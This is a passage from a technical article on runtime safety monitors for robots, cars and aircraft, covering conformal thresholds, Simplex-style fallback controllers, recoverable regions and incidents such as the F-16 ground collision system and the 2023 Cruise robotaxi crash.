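Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that the monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 safe runs. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real, so the monitor intervenes 6.5 times for every failure it catches. The alarms are still informative, because about 15% of runs with an alarm fail, compared with about 0.1% of runs without one.

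For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% while it still caught as many failures. Test results can hide this problem because researchers often make failures common to have enough to study. If half of the runs failed, about 95% of the monitor's alarms would be real at its current false alarm rate.

The rates also depend on whether the developer counts runs or individual checks. Small chances at each check add up, as they do with SHAIL's hand-back rule, so a threshold set for single checks can be far too sensitive for whole runs.

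### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a proven limit on its error rate and does not need calibrated probabilities. In the split version, the developer trains the predictor on some runs and keeps N others for calibration. Each calibration run gets a single score, such as the highest risk the predictor returned during the run.

The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, which means that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, the chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is exactly

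k/(N + 1)

To make this chance at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the developer accepts, k has to be at least (N + 1)(1 − α). Ranks are whole numbers, so the developer rounds up:

k = ceil((N + 1)(1 − α))

With 19 calibration runs and α = 10%, k is 18, so the developer sets the threshold at the 18th smallest score. The next run's score exceeds it with probability 2/20, or 10%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of predictor, although a poor predictor makes the threshold less useful.

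The number of calibration runs limits how small α can be. With 50 runs and α = 1%, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the only valid threshold is infinite. A finite threshold requires at least 99 calibration runs for α = 1% and 999 for α = 0.1%.

The error rate of α is an average over both the new runs and the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, so a particular set may give a threshold with a higher error rate. With 50 independent calibration runs and α = 12%, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose true error rate is above 20%. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 12%, the developer would have to set the threshold at the 49th smallest score instead of the 45th.

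A limit on the average rate of missed failures may not hold for each kind of situation. If 10% of failures involve a cyclist and the monitor misses all of these and no others, it meets a 10% limit but gives cyclists no protection.

### Which error the guarantee limits

If all the calibration runs were successful, the guarantee applies to the next successful run. The score of that run exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, so the guarantee limits false alarms. It does not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

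Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER this way and point out that a similar guarantee for failures would require data from failures. But their proof does not cover the type of threshold that gave FIPER its best results.

To limit missed failures, the developer calibrates on failed runs and reverses the scores, so that a failed run with a low predicted risk gets a high score. With 50 failed runs and α = 12%, k is 45, and the 45th smallest reversed score corresponds to the sixth-lowest predicted risk. The monitor intervenes whenever the predicted risk is at least this high. It then misses the next failure with probability at most 6/51, or 11.8%. This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that intervened in every run would satisfy it.

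Kim and colleagues used these numbers for the pouring robot. They collected 50 runs in which it spilled rice, set α to 12% and calculated a separate threshold for each version of the predictor. They then tested each version 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. When the monitor intervened, the robot stopped moving.

| Sensors | Risk at which the monitor intervenes | Full bottle, spills | Empty bottle, unnecessary stops |
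|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 40% |

Both versions spilled rice in 7 of 50 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 12%. The camera-only version made twice as many unnecessary stops as the other because its predictions were poor. It stopped 86% of the runs with a full bottle and 82% of those with an empty one, so its stops barely depended on whether the bottle was full. Stopping 88% of all runs at random would also have met the 12% target.

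Failed runs are harder to collect than successful ones. If 1% of runs fail, collecting the 99 failures needed for a 1% limit would take about 9,900 runs. Developers can collect 50 rice spills with little harm, but not 50 car crashes. They can produce failures in a simulator, but the guarantee then covers simulated failures, which may differ from real ones.

### A monitor for flight tests

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) takes the simulator approach. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour engineers do not yet know, and have to abort before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder in one direction and then the other, for one second each way. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least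 0.25 seconds before that happens.

Feldman and colleagues randomly varied the constants in the aircraft's equations of motion until they had 50 unsafe runs, along with the safe runs that came up on the way. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It takes the last three sets of measurements, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to predict the measurements 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. It calculates the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest example from an unsafe run, and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest example from a safe run. A low result means danger.
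3. It compares the result with a threshold from the 50 unsafe runs, and warns the pilot if the result is at or below it.

To save data, the developers use the same 50 unsafe runs both as examples and for calibration. They score each run against the other 49, so that no run is its own nearest neighbour. The pilot also sees a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the danger.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten separate datasets and tested it on 500 simulated runs. The share of missed failures stayed below every target they tried. The monitor also left more safe runs alone than versions without the prediction step. Only one alternative did better, a simple check of whether the predicted sideways acceleration was close to 0.5 g. That check needs an explicit limit, whereas the nearest-neighbour method is meant for cases where nobody can specify one, such as when the only label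 is an expert's judgement that a run was dangerous.

The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is drawn at random in the same way as the simulated ones. If the aircraft's constants lie outside the simulated range, the guarantee does not apply. If they lie inside, a 10% limit on missed failures applies across the range of possible aircraft. It does not mean that the monitor will warn the pilot on nine out of ten dangerous flights in this aircraft. In this model, the same aircraft and pilot inputs always produce the same flight, so the monitor either warns every time or fails every time.

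The guarantee also covers only the warning itself. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to an expected signal, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. The experiment did not test whether a pilot could abort in time.

### Choosing among several controllers

A planner that compares many controllers and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Suppose that ten controllers each have a true risk of 5%, and the planner estimates each risk from 20 independent rollouts. A given controller shows no failures with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability that at least one of the ten shows no failures is

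1 − (1 − 0.36)^10 ≈ 0.99

The planner therefore almost always finds a controller with an estimated risk of zero, although the true risk is 5%. Each estimate is unbiased, but the error comes entirely from choosing the lowest.

In this example the choice does no harm, because all ten controllers are equally risky, but the gate would wrongly treat the situation as safe. If the risks differ, the planner may also choose badly. With one controller at 2% and nine at 10%, there is a 23% chance that the safest controller shows at least one failure while one of the others shows none. The planner then picks a controller five times as dangerous. The contingency planner described earlier chooses in this way, but between only two controllers.

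Using an upper confidence bound in place of the average, such as the 13.9% calculated earlier for 20 clean rollouts, would avoid an estimate of zero. But with ten controllers, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong can be much higher than 5%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.5% for each. The bound after 20 clean rollouts then becomes

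1 − 0.005^(1/20) ≈ 0.233

or 23.3%. To bring the corrected bound below 1%, each controller would need 528 clean rollouts instead of 299, or 5,280 in total.

The planner needs fewer rollouts if it chooses a winner from the first 200 and then evaluates only that controller with new ones. The new rollouts played no part in the choice, so they need no correction, and 299 without a failure bring the bound below 1%, for a total of 499. However, the winner may fail this test. Even a controller with a true risk of only 0.1% fails at least once in 299 rollouts about a quarter of the time. If the planner then tests the second-best controller, and then the third, until one passes, that controller may have passed by luck, so the bound needs a correction for the number of attempts. All of these calculations must also finish before the traffic changes.

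Selection can undermine a conformal guarantee in the same way. Suppose that ten options are all unsafe and the monitor misses each with probability 10%, independently. At least one option passes the monitor with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and the planner will select from those that pass. To keep the overall chance below 10%, the developer could limit each option's chance to 1%, which requires 99 failed runs for calibration and causes more false alarms. The developer could instead calibrate on complete decisions, using one score for the whole set of options.

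### Search beyond the training data

A planner that searches a continuous range of actions can compare thousands of candidates, and many will be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. The predictor makes larger errors on these, and the search favours candidates whose errors make them look better than they are.

In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with world models that predict the results of actions from camera images. The training data contains purposeful movements, such as a four-legged robot coordinating its eight joints to walk. But the planner draws its first candidates from a normal distribution, so the commands it proposes for different joints are random and unrelated. It then keeps the candidates with the best predicted results and searches near them, much as Zhang and Guo's planner does with predicted risk.

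The world models' errors were several times larger on these first candidates than on the recorded data. On four simulated tasks, the planner reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but 42% of goals 80 steps away.

Skill-JEPA makes the planner's candidates resemble the training data. A neural network compresses each sequence of four actions into a code, called a skill, and another network turns it back into actions that suit the current state. Training pushes the skills towards the normal distribution that the planner samples from, so a random draw becomes a plausible movement. With the same planner and data, success at 80 steps rose from 42% to 62%. In a maze with the four-legged robot, success at a distance of two cells rose from 0.4% to 38%. When Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the part of the training that matches the two distributions, skills were no better than ordinary actions on one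 of the four tasks and clearly worse on the other three.

They also prove a limit on the prediction error:

average error on the planner's first candidates ≤ average error on the training skills + B√(D/2)

where B is the largest possible error and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The limit covers one prediction step and only the first candidates. Once the planner starts to refine its search, the candidates no longer follow the original distribution. On one navigation task, picking the best of the first candidates reached 94% of the distant goals, while the full search reached 69%. This is what one would expect if more search finds more of the model's errors, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

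These tests measured whether the planner reached its goal, not whether it stayed safe, but the same problem applies to safety predictors. On the recorded data, the world model with skills was no more accurate than the others, so testing on that data would not have shown its advantage. Developers should therefore measure a safety predictor's accuracy on the options the planner proposes.

A planner can also check whether a controller's training covers the current situation. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) train a robot to fit a gear onto a shaft while varying how the gear sits in its gripper. A second network learns the broadest range of these variations that the robot can handle. The planner compares this range with its current estimate of the gear's position. If the estimate is too uncertain, the planner can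 have the robot look more closely at the gear before inserting it. The check predicts whether the insertion will succeed, so a planner would need a separate check for safety.

### Changes in policy or setting

A conformal guarantee no longer holds if the new runs differ from the calibration runs in a way that affects the scores. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures in which the car ahead brakes, but only 20% of those in which a car cuts in from the side. If cut-ins make up 10% of the failures in the calibration data, the monitor misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9% of all failures. In a city where cut-ins make up half of the failures, the same monitor with the same threshold misses 40.5%.

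A change in the failure rate alone matters less. If failures become ten times as common but the mix of failures stays the same, a monitor calibrated on failed runs still misses the same share of them, although a larger share of its alarms will be real.

The developer can cause a shift in the data without changing the setting. A retrained planner may start the "accelerate" option in tighter gaps than the old one, producing new kinds of failure. Switching on the monitor also changes the data, because the gate blocks some options and hand-backs interrupt others. A developer who calibrated with the gate off should therefore recheck the error rate with it on.

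### Thresholds that adapt while the system runs

Adaptive conformal inference updates the threshold after every prediction, so it does not need exchangeable data. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers for systems whose behaviour changes over time. A predictor estimates the next state's safety margin, which is negative if the state violates a constraint. The controller may use a command only if the predicted margin is at least as large as a buffer.

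The buffer comes from recent prediction errors. It is just large enough to cover a share 1 − δ of them, and the standard method changes δ after each step k:

δ(k+1) = δ(k) + γ(α − e(k))

Here e(k) is 1 if the latest prediction error was larger than the buffer and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of such errors, and γ controls how fast δ adapts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error larger than the buffer lowers δ by 0.009, which enlarges the buffer. Each step without such an error raises δ by 0.001. The two effects balance when one step in ten has such an error.

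Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

average of e = α + (δ(1) − δ(T+1))/(γT)

Once δ falls below 0, the buffer becomes as large as the largest possible error, so no error can exceed it and δ rises again. This keeps δ within a fixed range, so the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the long run, the share of errors that exceed the buffer is therefore α, whatever happens to the system. A violation can happen only when an error exceeds the buffer, so violations are no more frequent than these errors.

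The guarantee covers the long-run average error rate, not the risk of the next decision. If δ starts at 0.1 in the example, the method permits up to 12 errors in a row, or 1.2 seconds of errors at ten steps per second, before the buffer reaches its maximum. The average would still meet its target, because the method can offset these errors with a long cautious period afterwards. That may be acceptable for a robot that briefly leaves its preferred temperature range, but later caution cannot make up for a car crash.

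The standard method also reacts in the same way to a near miss and a disaster. Wu and colleagues replace e(k) with

L(k) = e(k)(1 + βc(k))

where c(k) is the severity of the violation, from 0 to 1, and β determines how much severity counts. With β = 100, a violation of severity 0.05 counts as six ordinary errors and lowers δ by 0.059 instead of 0.009. Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run frequency of violations is at most α and that their average severity per step is at most α/β.

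They tested the method in four simulations of 10,000 steps each, in which better performance brought the system closer to a violation. In one, a car in a valley scored better the faster it went, while its engine gradually lost power. The table gives results from a single random seed, with costs in thousandths. A lower task cost means better performance.

| Method | Target α | Steps with a violation | Average severity per step | Task cost |
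|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 3.76 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.79 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.23 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.07 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method had far fewer and milder violations but performed slightly worse. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage in all four simulations. But the standard method with a 1% target did better on all three measures than the cost-aware method with a 10% target. Much of the advantage may therefore come from greater caution overall, which a developer could also get by lowering α. A fairer test would compare the two methods at settings that give the same task performance.

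The proofs also assume that every state the system can reach has at least one permitted command, even when the buffer is at its largest. Wu and colleagues expect a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, to provide that command. The policy can provide it only within its recoverable region, and adjusting the threshold does not help outside that region.

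## The fallback controller and the moment of switching

However well a developer sets the threshold, the gate has to act while the vehicle is still in the recoverable region.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its brakes take effect after a delay of τ seconds and then slow it at a rate a. To stop, it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second on a dry road, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 7.5 + 18.75, or 26.3 metres. On a wet road, where braking is limited to 4 metres per second squared, it is 35.6 metres. An obstacle 30 metres ahead is therefore inside the recoverable region on the dry road but outside it on the wet one.

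On the dry road the car has 3.7 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second. If the monitor assumes a dry road and waits that long before switching, but the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at 8.7 metres per second. If the monitor switches immediately on the wet road, the car still hits the obstacle, at 6.7 metres per second.

### Allowing one more command

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to apply Sha's test of whether the fallback could still handle the state that follows a command. The monitor checks which states the system could reach if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the fallback ran from then on. It rejects the command if any of those states, before or after the switch, is forbidden.

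Suppose the car on the dry road is 30 metres from the obstacle, and its controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. After one more interval, the gap would be 28.5 metres and the fallback would need 26.9 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. After a second interval, the gap would be 27.0 metres and the fallback would need 27.5, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The car stops 1.6 metres short of the obstacle.

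Each command that passes the check leaves the car in a state the fallback can handle, so the monitor never refuses a command too late. This holds only if the monitor and the fallback both run in every interval. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes one of them and leaves the machine unprotected.

A simpler method, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls common, shrinks the recoverable region by a fixed margin that covers the furthest the state could move in one interval. In the example, the gap can shrink by 1.5 metres in 0.1 seconds while the stopping distance grows by 0.6 metres, so the monitor switches whenever the gap exceeds the stopping distance by less than 2.1 metres. This takes almost no computing, but it ignores the controller's command, so with a gap of 28 metres the monitor would switch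 even if the controller were about to brake.

### Computing the recoverable region

The stopping formula defines the whole recoverable region for a vehicle that brakes in a straight line. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of it, without the delay, for a small ground rover. Most other fallbacks have no such formula, so engineers use one of three techniques.

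A Lyapunov function gives each state a number V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the fallback is in control. If V starts at or below some level c, it therefore stays at or below c. If every state with V ≤ c is safe, all of these states are recoverable.

Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a corridor. Let y be its distance from the centre in metres and v its sideways speed in metres per second. The fallback applies a sideways acceleration of −y − v, which pushes the drone back and damps its motion. With V = y² + v², the rate of change of V is

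2yv + 2v(−y − v) = −2v²

Under the fallback controller, V = y² + v² never increases, where y is the drone's distance from the centre of the corridor in metres and v is its sideways speed in metres per second. The drone can therefore recover from every state in which V ≤ 1. If it is 0.5 metres from the centre and drifting outwards at 0.8 metres per second, V is 0.89 and the fallback can keep it in the corridor. At 0.8 metres and the same speed, V is 1.28, and the fallback would let it drift to 1.02 metres, which is outside the corridor.

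The method usually excludes some recoverable states. At 0.8 metres and 0.7 metres per second, V is 1.13, so a monitor using this region would already have switched, although the drone would have turned back at 0.98 metres.

A Lyapunov function V can also limit how long recovery takes. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup controllers for guaranteeing only that the system will recover eventually. They require V to fall by at least a fixed percentage of its current value at every step. If that percentage is 20%, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 21 steps.

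A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative inside a region and positive outside it. If the system starts inside the region, the fallback keeps the function from rising above zero, so the system stays there. The system doesn't have to settle at a target, so a barrier certificate can also cover a fallback that keeps the system moving, such as one that flies an aircraft in circles. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses these certificates to prove the fallback safe and to derive the switching condition. In its case study, a neural network controls a small local electricity grid, and the grid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network. Suitable functions are hard to find. Adhikary and Dey describe the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in general.

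The third technique computes the fallback's reachable set from a small block of starting states. If every path from the block stays safe and ends in a region already proven, the whole block is recoverable. Otherwise the program splits the block and tries again. This method can cover irregular regions that a Lyapunov function misses, but the computation may take hours, so engineers usually run it before the vehicle is in use.

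### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

No precomputed region can cover every arrangement of cars, cyclists and parked lorries. A monitor can instead find one backup plan for the present situation, check it, and keep it ready until it has a newer one.

*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a method for cars in which the planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do. The monitor then computes every movement that traffic law allows them, and finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid a collision, whichever of these movements they make. It plans a "fail-safe trajectory" from this point, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may follow the proposed path only up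 to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached.

If the monitor can't verify the next proposal, the car continues with the previous plan, including its fail-safe trajectory. It returns to normal driving as soon as the monitor verifies a new proposal. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, so it always has a verified plan.

Swerving can make the recoverable region much larger. In these tests, the car could brake at up to 4 metres per second squared and accelerate sideways at up to 8, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it needs 32.6 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 metres into the next lane takes √(2 × 3.5/8) + 0.3, or about 1.24 seconds, in which the car covers 18.5 metres. If the next lane is free, the car can get 14 metres closer to the obstacle before it reacts.

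Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The monitor still stopped the car just in front of a foam dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the hard shoulder. The checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail.

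Pek and Althoff also recorded a human driving 17 kilometres through traffic near Munich and later ran the monitor on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, the monitor failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. They judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. More than half of the other 54 happened because the monitor had no information about who had right of way, and 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a plan. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

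These results suggest that a monitor can account for every legal movement without constantly stopping the car. But the monitor never controlled the car in this traffic, so the recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to its braking. The guarantee also assumes legal behaviour, so the car should not cause a collision, but someone who breaks the rules may still hit it.

### Black-Box Simplex

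Pek and Althoff generate their backup plans with an optimisation method that is fast and easy to audit. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, allow any method, even a neural network that sometimes produces unsafe plans. At each step, their system works as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
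2. The fallback controller produces a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence, or computes its reachable set if there is uncertainty. If the sequence is safe forever, it replaces the one in memory. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the old sequence stays.
4. The system carries out the first command in memory and deletes it. When only one command is left, the system repeats it indefinitely.

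If the first stored sequence is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. A monitor that rejected every sequence would also meet this condition, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the high-performance controller stays in control throughout if it never makes recovery impossible, the fallback always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the monitor always accepts it.

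The monitor can't simulate forever, so each sequence has to end in a state safe to continue from. For a car, this may be a standstill at the roadside. In the first case study, simulated robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side, and a sequence was acceptable if it ended with the robots moving in straight lines that would never meet. Mehmood and colleagues weakened both controllers by cutting short their calculations. In a test with 12 robots, the monitor fell back on a stored sequence 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

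In the second study, groups of simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that researchers had mostly analysed with only two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
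| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to.

The F-16 checks used exact simulations with no wind or sensor error, so a real system would need an additional margin. It might also need a faster computer. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, while the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. A late check would not be dangerous, because the aircraft would follow the stored sequence, but the high-performance controller would rarely control the aircraft.

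Stored commands also cannot respond to new measurements. If the robots' speeds are slightly uncertain, their possible positions spread out over time, because nothing in the sequence corrects the error. Model predictive shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids this by keeping the fallback controller itself in reserve. The monitor simulates the learned controller's next action, followed by a fixed number of steps under the fallback. If the fallback reaches a state where it can remain safe, the monitor allows the action.

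| Method | What the monitor needs before the next move | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe trajectories | An evasive path that avoids every legal movement of other road users | The car continues with the last verified plan |
| Black-Box Simplex | A sequence that starts with the proposed command and stays safe forever | The system carries out the next stored command |
| Model predictive shielding | A simulated run in which the fallback reaches a lasting safe state | The fallback controller takes over |

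### Switching back

Phan and colleagues point out that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. One bad command would therefore prevent a delivery robot from ever finishing its round. But if the monitor switches back as soon as the state is recoverable, the high-performance controller may immediately repeat the same mistake. A car could then alternate between accelerating and braking several times a second. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out the machinery and makes the ride very uncomfortable.

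One remedy is to require a margin before switching back. The car from the stopping example might switch to the fallback when it has no distance to spare, but switch back only when it has 5 metres to spare. Another is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, such as two seconds, even if the danger passes sooner. This minimum must apply only to the fallback. If the high-performance controller also had to keep control for two seconds after each switch back, the monitor could not intervene if danger returned within that time.

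To decide when to switch back from the fallback controller, Phan and colleagues use a margin for their rover. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, they simulate the neural controller for a number of steps and switch back only if it would not trigger the fallback again within those steps. They found that the exact margin or number of steps made little difference. Neither choice affects safety, because the monitor still checks every command after the switch.

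Unlike a margin, the look-ahead tests the controller that is about to take over. A car may be far from an obstacle even though that controller would drive straight at it. A monitor that used only a margin would switch back to that controller, and the fallback would have to intervene again a few seconds later.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller while the fallback is in charge. The neural controller keeps proposing commands, which the system only simulates for one step, and the system gives a large penalty to any that would make recovery impossible. In a separate experiment with the pendulum, they compared this penalty with a method that replaces each bad command with the fallback's command and trains on the replacement. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained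 with penalties never did. This supports Yang and colleagues' criticism of methods that leave a planner's rejected choices out of its training.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

A single fallback controller may be too weak in some situations and needlessly slow in others. With several fallbacks, the monitor can allow a command if at least one of them could recover from the result, so the high-performance controller has more freedom.

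Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested this with a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Both of its fallback controllers steer towards a point further along the path. The one that drives at 1 metre per second can recover from more states, while the one that drives at 1.5 metres per second usually returns to the path sooner.

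Before the robot is used, a program computes the recoverable region of each fallback for different ranges of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes for each design. On the road, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable for every curvature the robot may meet during a recovery. It then predicts the state after the next command and checks whether any fallback could recover from it. If none could, the monitor rejects the command and activates the fallback that passed the check one step earlier.

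During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster fallback once the robot enters that fallback's region. It never switches back to a slower one, so it can't alternate rapidly between fallbacks. The high-performance controller takes over again when the robot is inside a small region around the path.

In 4,000 simulated runs, Jäger and colleagues reversed the high-performance controller's steering for three seconds. The simulation used the same equations as the proof, and the robot always stayed within 1 metre. With both fallbacks available, the high-performance controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres before the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 metres with only one of them and 0.39 metres with only the other.

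On the real robot, the same one-step check failed badly. Jäger and colleagues made the monitor look further ahead by assuming the high-performance controller would repeat its command for longer. The table combines their results from three circular tracks and gives the number of interventions in which the robot went beyond the 1-metre limit.

| Time the monitor looks ahead | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
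|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one step) | 10 of 16 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.25 seconds | 13 of 24 | 14 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0 of 41 | 0 of 45 | 3 of 43 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0 of 25 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 |

With the one-step check, the robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres from its path. The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the fallback needed more room than the proof allowed. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead solved the problem in these tests, but this figure came from trial and error and is not covered by the proof. If the interventions are independent, 70 interventions without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

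At 0.5 seconds, the robot did worse with both fallbacks than with either alone. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switches that went directly to the faster fallback. Additional fallbacks enlarge the recoverable region in theory, but each one adds another region that the model may represent incorrectly.

They also tested the monitor with a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an outdoor track, the monitor intervened briefly about once per run, not counting the start and finish, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

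### Physical faults

A recoverable region can also become inaccurate while the system is running. Damage to a wing or a worn wheel changes how the machine moves, and the fallback may then be unable to recover from states that were once safe.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an "uncertainty monitor" to detect physical changes in the machine. The monitor calculates how the machine should move under the commands it receives and subtracts this from the measured motion. If the difference exceeds a threshold, something physical has changed, and the fallback takes over even if the machine is still well inside its recoverable region. The usual rule of switching at the edge of that region still applies to software faults. These do not trigger the uncertainty monitor, because a machine that correctly obeys a bad command still moves as expected.

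The fallback must also work on the damaged machine. It estimates the unexpected forces and cancels as much of them as it can. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha prove that it keeps the machine within a fixed distance ε of the path an undamaged one would follow, so they shrink the recoverable region by ε. Larger possible faults make ε larger, and for large enough faults no region is left. To regain some of the lost space, they also allow several fallbacks and activate one whose region contains the current state.

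In 99.9% of 5,000 simulated flights with a physical fault, the uncertainty monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds. In another simulation, it missed a fault that caused very rapid vibrations, because it filters out fast changes. The rule at the edge of the region would catch this kind of fault later.

The proof requires known limits on how severe a fault can be, and it excludes faults in sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out commands). In cars, a monitor that compares expected and measured motion also can't detect an icy road until the car brakes or turns. In the stopping example, the difference between 6 and 4 metres per second squared would appear only after the brakes took effect, when the car might already be too close to stop.

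### The F-16 and the Cruise robotaxi

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has only one fallback manoeuvre, an automatic pull-up. While the pilot flies, the system keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if the pull-up began at its current position, speed and attitude. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes over when the path comes too close to the ground.

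In the 2016 rescue over Arizona, the system predicted only that the aircraft was about to reach the last point at which a pull-up would clear the ground. It did not need to diagnose what was wrong with the student pilot. This approach suited the problem because terrain does not move and, at that moment, hardly any other manoeuvre could have been better than pulling up.

A robotaxi in city traffic has more than one plausible fallback, and the best choice depends on what has just happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, which would clear the lane after a minor side collision. The car dragged her about 20 feet before it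 stopped again, and she was seriously injured.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. According to the recall notice, the collision detection software could make a car pull over after some crashes when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is recoverable only if nobody is under or directly beside the car, and the software did not establish this. Staying still also has risks, since another driver may hit the car, but these are usually smaller, and the car can move later if the way turns out to be clear. If the software can't fully determine what happened in a collision, the car should therefore stay still unless there is positive evidence that moving is safe.

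### When no option is predicted safe

Sooner or later, a monitor will reject every option, including the fallback. This can mean that all of them will probably end in a collision, or only that the monitor could not prove any of them safe in time. If the check was too slow or too cautious, the last verified plan is usually the best choice. Both fail-safe trajectories and Black-Box Simplex use that plan automatically.

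The old plan may no longer be valid if another driver has done something outside the limits that the monitor assumed. The planner then has to choose the least harmful option, so the predictor should also estimate how severe each collision would be. On the wet road in the stopping example, braking and holding speed both end in a collision, so a predictor that returns only 1 or 0 scores both as 0, even though braking reduces the impact speed from 15 to 6.7 metres per second and the impact energy by 80%.

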